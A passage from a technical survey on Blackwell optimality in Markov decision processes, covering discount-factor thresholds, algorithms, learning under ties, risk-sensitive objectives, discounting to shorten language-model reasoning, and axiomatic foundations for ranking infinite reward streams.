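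Near-ties in bias push the threshold towards 1. Suppose the rewards 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … become x, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, where x is small and positive. The policy that earns them now has a higher bias than the one that earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, so it is Blackwell optimal, but its discounted value is higher only when γ is above (1 − x)/(1 + x). This threshold is 0.980 for x = 0.01 and 0.998 for x = 0.001. At x = 0, the other policy has the higher discounted value for every discount factor, so the threshold drops to 0. A tiny error in one reward can therefore move the threshold from 0 almost to 1.

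The example also shows that no bound on the threshold can depend on the number of states alone. The known bounds assume that the rewards are whole numbers between −W and W and that all transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M. The threshold is then a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and such roots cannot be arbitrarily close to a fixed value. By Cauchy's bound, if no coefficient exceeds H in absolute value, every positive root is at least 1/(2H), because for a smaller number the remaining terms would be too small to cancel the first non-zero one.

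Grand-Clément and Petrik used polynomials that compare every pair of policies. For n states, these have degree up to 2n − 1 and coefficients up to 2nW · 4^n · M^(2n). Allamigeon and colleagues proved in 2026 that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which gives a degree of at most n − 1 and much smaller coefficients. Writing ρ* for the interest rate at the threshold, they obtain

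ρ* ≥ 1/(4W · M^(n−1) · C),

where C is the largest binomial coefficient of the form "n + 1 choose k". For ten states with W = 1 and M = 2, the right side is 1/946,176, so a discount factor of 0.999999 is always enough. Cauchy's bound applied to the 2023 polynomials guarantees only that 1 − 10^(−19) is enough.

The threshold can be this close to 1. In an example from the 2026 paper, restated here for an agent that maximises reward, the agent can do nothing for a reward of 0 or take a reward of −1 to start a chain of n − 1 random steps. Each step succeeds with probability 1/M, and a failure sends the agent back to the start. Completing the chain gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Retrying until the chain is complete has an average reward of 1, but if the chain is nine fair coin tosses, it beats doing nothing only when γ is above about 0.998. If each of the nine steps succeeds with probability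 1/10, γ must be above about 1 − 10^(−9). The dependence on M in the lower bound is therefore as good as possible, while the factor C may be avoidable.

The less strict criteria have their own thresholds. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, gave the first bounds on the thresholds for d-sensitive optimality with d above −1. For random transitions, they assumed that every policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. Allamigeon and colleagues remove this assumption and correct a 2025 bound that relied on a theorem stated without one of its conditions.

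For deterministic transitions, the 2026 bounds on 1/(1 − γ) for average and bias optimality grow only like n³ and n⁴, where n is the number of states. With 100 states and W = 1, they guarantee that a discount-optimal policy is average-optimal once 1 − γ is below about 1.5 · 10^(−6), and bias-optimal once it is below about 6 · 10^(−8). For Blackwell optimality, the required value of 1/(1 − γ) can grow faster than any power of n, even in the deterministic case.

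### Algorithms

The standard bounds on the running time of discounted solvers grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so a factor of 0.999999 can require a lot of computation. Policy iteration can avoid the discount factor by working with the coefficients y₋₁, y₀, y₁ and so on. It first improves the average, then keeps only the actions that tie on the average and compares those by bias, continuing through as many coefficients as the chosen criterion requires. This depends on detecting ties exactly, which is possible when rewards and probabilities are rational.

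Extreme thresholds may also be rare. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, add independent random noise to every reward in two-player games where players take turns moving a token on a graph. With probability 1, the resulting game has exactly one Blackwell-optimal pair of strategies. A version of policy iteration that restarts with the discount factors 1 − e^(−1), 1 − e^(−2), 1 − e^(−3) and so on finds optimal strategies in expected time polynomial in the size of the game.

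This explains why policy iteration usually works well in practice, but it does not solve the game without noise. In the example with x = 0, the noise would decide which policy is best. The result also does not extend to policy iteration with random transitions, for which earlier work found perturbed MDPs where the algorithm takes more than polynomial time.

### What a learner can find out

An agent that has to estimate the rewards and probabilities cannot recognise exact ties. Boone and Tuynman illustrate the problem with two states, A and B. In A, the agent can stay for a reward of 2 or move to B for a reward of 0. In B, it can move to A for 3 or stay for 2 + θ. It knows everything except θ, which it can only estimate from noisy rewards.

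If θ is positive, settling in B has the better average, and if θ is negative, settling in A does. At θ = 0 the averages tie, but settling in A has the higher bias, by 2 when the agent starts in A and by 1 when it starts in B. In that case, recommending the best policy for the current estimate of θ fails, because the estimate is above 0 about half the time, no matter how much data the agent collects.

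Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats any difference smaller than t^(−1/4) at step t as a tie and goes on to the next coefficient. This tolerance shrinks to zero, but more slowly than the estimation errors, so the algorithm eventually identifies both ties and true differences correctly. They prove that, in finite MDPs where the agent can get from any state to any other, the probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to 0 for each of the criteria from average to Blackwell optimality.

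Knowing when the recommendation is right is harder. Boone and Tuynman prove that a learner can stop in finite time and name a policy that is optimal with probability at least 1 − δ if and only if the MDP has a single Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman optimal if its average and bias satisfy the optimality equations, so that no single change of action is an improvement when measured by the policy's own values.

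At θ = 0, settling in A and settling in B are both Bellman optimal. An agent settled in B gets 4 over two steps by staying, but only 3 by visiting A, where it gets 3 and then 0. An agent in A that plans to move to B gets a reward of 2 by waiting one more step, which is no more than its average. The learner can never certify a choice, because no amount of data rules out values of θ slightly above or below 0.

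The condition is the same for every criterion, so asking only for an average-optimal policy doesn't make certification possible. Accepting a loss of ε in the average helps here, because either policy is acceptable when θ is close to 0.

### Risk-sensitive objectives

Blackwell's theorem concerns expected rewards. A risk-sensitive agent may instead maximise (1/λ) · ln E[e^(λS)], where S is the discounted total reward and a negative λ makes the agent risk-averse. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, explain why the theorem does not extend to this objective.

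Discounting shrinks later rewards, and this objective is less averse to small gambles than to large ones. Suppose λ = −1 and the agent chooses at every step between a certain 0.8 and a coin toss for 0 or 2. When the discount weight is 1, the coin toss is as good as a certain 0.57, so the agent takes the 0.8. When the weight has fallen to 0.1, the coin toss is as good as a certain 0.095 and the safe reward is only 0.08, so the agent tosses the coin. The agent switches at step 90 with a discount factor of 0.99 and at step 890 with 0.999, so no policy is optimal for both factors, or for all factors close to 1.

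The proof of Blackwell's theorem fails because the optimal policy now depends on the step number, so finitely many policies are no longer enough. Pitera and Stettner report a weaker version that holds in finite MDPs where every action can lead from any state to any other. For each step n, if the discount factor is close enough to 1, the rule that the discounted-optimal policy uses at step n would be optimal for the undiscounted risk-sensitive average if the agent used it at every step. In the example, this rule is to take the 0.8. But for any discount factor below 1, the agent eventually acts almost as if it didn't mind risk.

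### Infinitely many states

The waiting problem has no Blackwell-optimal policy, because its best stopping time grows without bound as γ approaches 1. Stopping at step t is optimal only for γ between 1 − 1/t² and 1 − 1/(t+1)², and waiting forever is never optimal. Blackwell's proof requires finitely many crossings, but this problem has infinitely many, and they accumulate at 1.

Every policy has an average reward of 0, so the average does not distinguish between them. No policy is bias optimal, because a policy that stops at step t has a bias equal to its total reward, t/(t+1), which has no maximum. No policy is overtaking optimal either, because stopping one step later always overtakes stopping now. If the problem ends after m steps, it has finitely many states, and stopping at step m is Blackwell optimal. This policy is optimal once the discount factor reaches 1 − 1/m², which is 0.999999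 for m = 1,000.

Some problems with infinitely many states do have a Blackwell-optimal policy. In *The Value of Temporary Control for the M/M/1 Queue* (2026), a queue can grow without limit, and the operator can temporarily pay for faster service. The best policy is to pay whenever the queue is longer than a certain length. As discounting weakens, this length never increases. Since it is a nonnegative whole number, it eventually stops changing, and the policy with that final length is Blackwell optimal. In the waiting problem, by contrast, the best stopping time rises without limit as discounting weakens.

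### Shorter reasoning in language models

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used Blackwell optimality to shorten the reasoning that language models write before an answer. They treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as one step. The only reward is 1 at the end if the answer is correct. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful responses have an average length of L steps, then for γ close to 1 its discounted value is approximately

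p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

As γ approaches 1, discounting ranks policies by success probability and uses response length only to break ties. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses. Such a policy exists whenever the agent chooses from finitely many policies.

If γ is too low, the agent gives up accuracy for speed. With γ = 0.9999, saving 100 tokens raises the value of a correct answer by about 1 per cent, so a model gains by saving them if it loses fewer than 1 in 100 of its correct answers as a result.

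The experiments multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token, but not for tokens needed for formatting or the final answer. A separate reward for correct formatting was not discounted. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because models dropped required tags or the last zeros of long numbers. A penalty kept each model close to a regularly updated copy of itself to prevent it from suddenly learning to stop reasoning.

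Ayoub and colleagues trained two smaller models on GSM8K and MATH, with three training runs each, and two larger ones on a different set of mathematics problems. The table compares training with and without discounting.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without discounting (%) | Accuracy with discounting (%) | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
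| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.46 | 29.85 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00 | 59.50 | 737 | 582 |
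| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00 | 10.67 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.21 | 27.43 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.13 | 34.76 | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13 to 43 per cent shorter, and accuracy fell in only three of the twelve comparisons, by at most 1.24 points. The gains of about 10 points on AMC 2023 do not follow from the theorem. They may be partly due to the training procedure, because Ayoub and colleagues let discounted models generate more responses where needed to make up for their shorter length. The experiment also does not test the theorem directly, since training a neural network need not find the best policy. Without discounting, extra tokens do not reduce a model's return, so even mild discounting could remove padding.

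The results also depend on how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. Among the discounted runs that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training, they reported the one with the shortest responses. In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, lowering γ kept shortening the responses but eventually reduced accuracy. They suggest choosing γ for each model and dataset with a bisection search that lowers it until training accuracy begins to fall below the undiscounted level.

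## What axioms allow when infinite reward streams are ranked

Each objective so far started as a formula. Another approach is to state conditions that a ranking of infinite reward streams should meet, then work out which formulas meet them. Economists have done this for consumption streams since 1960, and reinforcement learning researchers have more recently done it for agents.

### Why Koopmans' axioms give a geometric discount

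In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that a few simple postulates about preferences over infinite consumption streams imply impatience for broad classes of streams. He did not specify which streams the ranking covers, and his axioms unintentionally implied bounded utility. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) repaired his derivation in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*. Their version assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive, that the first step sometimes affects it, and that four further conditions hold.

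- Continuity: among streams that are constant from some step on, the ranking does not jump when the rewards change slightly.
- Tail robustness: if a stream is better than a constant stream, it remains better when that constant replaces all its rewards after a late enough step. The same holds for "worse". Each stream is also exactly as good as some constant stream.
- Separability: the preference between two pairs of rewards for the first two steps does not depend on what follows, as long as the same rewards follow both.
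- Stationarity: if two streams begin with the same reward, dropping it and moving everything else one step forward does not change their order.

A ranking meets these conditions exactly when it orders streams by u(x_1) + ρu(x_2) + ρ²u(x_3) + … for some continuous, nonconstant utility function u and some factor ρ between 0 and 1. The ranking determines ρ uniquely.

The main step resembles the proof that sliding weights must be geometric. Separability and stationarity together make the value a sum u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + …. By stationarity, u_2(x_1) + u_3(x_2) + … ranks streams in the same way, so u_{t+1} must equal ρu_t plus a constant, with the same ρ at every step. Continuity rules out ρ = 1, because with equal weights the stream 0, α, α, α, … beats 1, 0, 0, 0, … for every positive α but loses at α = 0. With a factor of 0.9, the preference switches at α = 1/9, where the two streams have equal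 value.

An agent with power weights violates stationarity. With weights t^−2, a reward of 0.3 at step 1 is worth more than a reward of 1 at step 2, since 0.3 exceeds 1/4. Putting a reward of 0 in front of both streams changes their values to 0.3/4 = 0.075 and 1/9 ≈ 0.111, which reverses the order. The agent still keeps to its plans, because its weights stay attached to the same time steps. Stationarity compares streams that all start now, so it coincides with time consistency only for an agent that restarts its weights at every step, which is the case Strotz studied.

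The preferences of the diner who dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row violate separability. If the third evening's meal is pizza, it is better to eat pizza and then Chinese food on the first two evenings than Chinese food and then pizza (2.8 against 2.5 in total). If the third meal is Chinese food, it is better to start with Chinese food and then have pizza (2.6 against 2.3).

Tail robustness limits how fast utility can grow. If consumption can grow by a factor of 1.05 per step and utility is proportional to consumption, discounted utility is finite for all such streams only if ρ is below 1/1.05, or about 0.952. Bleichrodt and colleagues rank only streams with finite discounted utility, and they express this restriction entirely in terms of preferences.

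### The case for treating all steps equally

With a factor of 0.99, all the rewards after step 1,000 have a combined weight of about 0.0043, if step 1 has weight 1. The agent would give up a reward of 1 at every one of those steps for an extra 0.005 at step 1. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* objects to this within Koopmans' own framework, because discounting can harm generations in the far future even when there is an available path on which well-being never falls.

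The objection is strongest when the steps are generations, because discounting then favours some people over others. It is weaker for a single agent. An agent that may not survive can weight each reward by its chance of receiving it and still care equally about every reward it does receive.

Equal treatment usually means that swapping the rewards of two steps leaves a stream as good as before. The Pareto condition requires that a stream become strictly better if some rewards rise and none fall. In 1965 Peter Diamond proved that no complete and transitive ranking meets both conditions and is also continuous under uniformly small changes in the rewards. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function can represent a ranking that meets both conditions, even if continuity is not required.

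The second result has a short proof that uses only rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose a function W assigns a number to every stream and meets both conditions.

1. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as q_1, q_2, q_3, …. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 at every step n for which q_n < r, and 0 elsewhere.
2. Let y(r) be the stream x(r) with one of its zeros changed to a 1. By the Pareto condition, W(y(r)) is greater than W(x(r)), which leaves a gap between the two numbers.
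3. Take a larger number s. Infinitely many rational numbers lie between r and s, so x(s) has all the 1s of x(r) and infinitely many more. Move the extra 1 in y(r) to one of those steps. This exchange does not change W, and the resulting stream has 1s only where x(s) has them, but fewer. W(y(r)) is therefore less than W(x(s)).
4. The gap for r thus lies entirely below the gap for s. Every real number between 0 and 1 has its own gap, no two gaps overlap, and each contains a rational number. That would require at least as many rational numbers as real ones, which is false.

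But a ranking need not come from a function, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings meeting both conditions exist, though his result doesn't supply a usable one. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that no such ranking is measurable, that the axioms used in almost all of formal economics cannot settle whether such a ranking exists, and that nobody can describe one explicitly. Greinecker and Nielsen later gave a counterexample to the paper's first theorem in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, but Zame's other results stand.

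*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion by a different proof. It shows that any complete ranking that treats steps equally and rewards every improvement would yield a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets inside the collection and some outside it. Proving that a non-Ramsey set exists requires the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without constructing them. An explicitly described ranking with both properties must therefore leave some pairs of streams unranked.

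### What this means for overtaking and the average

| Objective | Ranks every pair of bounded streams | Treats all steps equally | Rewards every improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric or power weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime | Yes | No | No |
| Lower limit of the average | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overtaking | No | Yes | Yes |

Overtaking, which compares cumulative rewards from some step on, meets both conditions, so the gaps in its ranking are unavoidable. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extends Basu and Mitra's theorem to show that no real-valued function preserves the overtaking ranking. A designer who uses overtaking can therefore compare many pairs of policies but cannot give all policies scores that match those comparisons.

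In 2018, Jonsson and Voorneveld proposed calling one stream at least as good as another if the lower limit of the difference between their discounted sums, as the discount factor approaches 1, is at least 0. This is the 0-discount criterion applied to reward streams, so it compares averages first. For a restricted class of streams, they derive the criterion from an axiom about delay, under which an initial reward equal to a stream's long-run average exactly compensates for starting the stream one step later.

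In the alternating-lead example, the stream 0, 2, 0, 2, … has an average of 1. Delaying it by one step and putting this average in front gives 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …. The axiom makes the two streams equally good, whereas overtaking leaves them unranked.

The criterion of Jonsson and Voorneveld also fails to rank Hutter's sequence, in which alternating runs of ones and zeros double in length, against the same sequence with ones and zeros exchanged. Hutter's sequence leads in total reward by 1, −1, 3, −5, 11, −21 and so on after successive runs. The criterion leaves the pair unranked because the discounted lead also swings between positive and negative, by ever larger amounts, as the discount factor approaches 1.

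### Deriving rewards and discounts for an agent

Koopmans' streams involve no chance. For agents in random environments, the usual starting point is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of preferences over lotteries. Their axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. Continuity means that if lottery A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. A preference meets these axioms exactly when it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

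If the outcomes are whole histories, the axioms allow any utility function of the history. One can always define the reward of a step as the change in utility it causes, but that reward may depend on everything that came before. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask when a reward that depends only on the latest transition is enough. A transition τ here consists of one observation and one action. They add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference, which for expected utilities amounts to

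u(τA) − u(τB) = γ(τ) · (u(A) − u(B)),

where τA is the transition τ followed by the future A. Putting τ in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a number γ(τ) between 0 and 1. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(τ) is the utility of τ alone, then

u(τA) = r(τ) + γ(τ) · u(A).

Conversely, every utility of this form satisfies the axiom. The discount may depend on the transition, as in White's task specification.

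Koopmans' separability would force a single discount factor. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and has a discount factor of 0.5, and another gives 0 and has a factor of 0.9. If the rest of the future is worth 1, the first action is better, by 1.5 to 0.9. If it is worth 5, the second is better, by 4.5 to 3.5. This reversal is reasonable if the factor of 0.5 represents a high risk that the interaction ends, but it violates separability because the choice between the actions depends on what comes later.

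Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already derived a discount factor that depends on the state and action. His agent ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy. Besides the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, he assumes that actions the agent can never take don't matter, that its preferences are the same before and after it chooses an action, and that they don't depend on time or history.

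Pitis allows the discount factor to exceed 1 at some steps, as long as there is discounting in the long run. Earlier authors had ruled this out because repeating a transition with a factor above 1 forever would give an infinite value. Pitis replies that such repetition may be impossible, as it is for an opening move in chess. Benthall and Lujan (2026) report in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* that John Stachurski and Junnan Zhang showed that the Bellman equation and the standard algorithms still work when the factor is below 1 on average in the long run. Factors alternating between 1.1 and 0.8 meet this condition, since their product is 0.88.

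For any fixed discount factor below 1, Pitis constructs rewards that leave the optimal policy and its values unchanged, but these rewards may rank other policies wrongly. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with a discount factor of 0.5 and leads to a state worth 10 under the best policy, so that the action is worth 6. To get 6 with a factor of 0.9, the reward must be −3. If the agent then acts so badly that the next state is worth 0, the action is really worth 1, but the fixed-factor model values it at −3 and ranks it below an alternative worth 0. This error matters for any agent that cannot find or represent the best policy.

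### Which assumptions do the work

These theorems do not guarantee that a best policy exists. Bowling and colleagues require a complete ranking only of lotteries over finite histories. They then rank one policy above another if, from some step on, they always prefer the histories it has produced so far. This is overtaking applied to discounted sums, and when all discount factors equal 1, it leaves the same pairs unranked as ordinary overtaking does. In the waiting problem with random rewards of 0 or 1, an agent that maximises its undiscounted total reward satisfies all five axioms but has no optimal policy. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe the rule for comparing policies as a natural choice, but only one of several.

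Pitis's horizon continuity axiom excludes this case. If the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility must approach that of the first policy as n grows. The waiting problem with equal weights violates this axiom because the utility drops to 0 if the agent waits forever. Even with this axiom, Pitis proves only that if an optimal policy exists, there is also one that depends on the current state alone.

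Independence rules out objectives with a constraint on an expected quantity, as Bowling and colleagues point out. Suppose an agent wants as much reward as possible, subject to an expected harm of at most 1/2. Plan A gives a reward of 2 and causes harm 1, plan B gives a reward of 1 and causes no harm, and plan C gives no reward and causes no harm. The agent prefers B to A, because A breaks the constraint. But an even chance of A or C meets the constraint and has an expected reward of 1, while an even chance of B or C has an expected reward of only 1/2. Mixing both plans with C therefore reverses the preference, which independence forbids.

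Dropping the continuity axiom leads to rewards with several components. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem of Melvin Hausner, which shows that an agent whose preferences need not satisfy continuity compares utility vectors lexicographically, looking at a later component only if all earlier ones tie. The paper's main case is an outcome so bad that the agent will not accept even a tiny increase in its probability for any gain elsewhere. Such an agent first minimises the probability of that outcome and then maximises its expected reward. In general, the discount becomes a matrix that depends on the transition, with zeros above the diagonal so that future gains in a lower-priority component cannot affect a higher one.

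The axiom that conflicts most with general reinforcement learning is temporal γ-indifference, which requires the ranking of two futures not to depend on the past. Suppose an agent acts once in each of two situations, and its goal is to choose different actions in them. If it chose left first, it should now choose right, and vice versa. The ranking of the same two futures therefore depends on the past, which violates the axiom. Abel and Ho cite a theorem, proved by David Abel and others in 2021, that for every finite controlled Markov process there is some set of acceptable policies that no reward that depends only on the latest experience can separate from the rest.

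One reply is to let the reward depend on more. Bowling and colleagues let the reward depend on the designer's observations, which may include a memory of earlier choices. Pitis treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same situation and the agent ranks all its future policies the same way after both, but there may be uncountably many such states.

Wyeth and Hutter object that axiomatic results of this kind typically rest on Markov assumptions that do not apply to agents like AIXI. The objection applies to the temporal γ-indifference axiom but not to the environments that Bowling and colleagues consider, which may depend on the whole past. Wyeth and Hutter's alternative, a continuous utility of the whole history, does not need that axiom but lacks the compact description that a reward and a discount provide.

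Haskell studies agents whose tastes depend on past consumption. His agent ranks complete life paths, so it can compare the same future plan after two different pasts. He keeps an axiom of dynamic consistency, under which a plan that is at least as good as another after every possible next state is at least as good now. With a few further conditions, the value of a plan is again recursive, but the rule for combining the present with the future may vary with the history. Haskell's problems have a last period, so his axioms need no condition on the far future.
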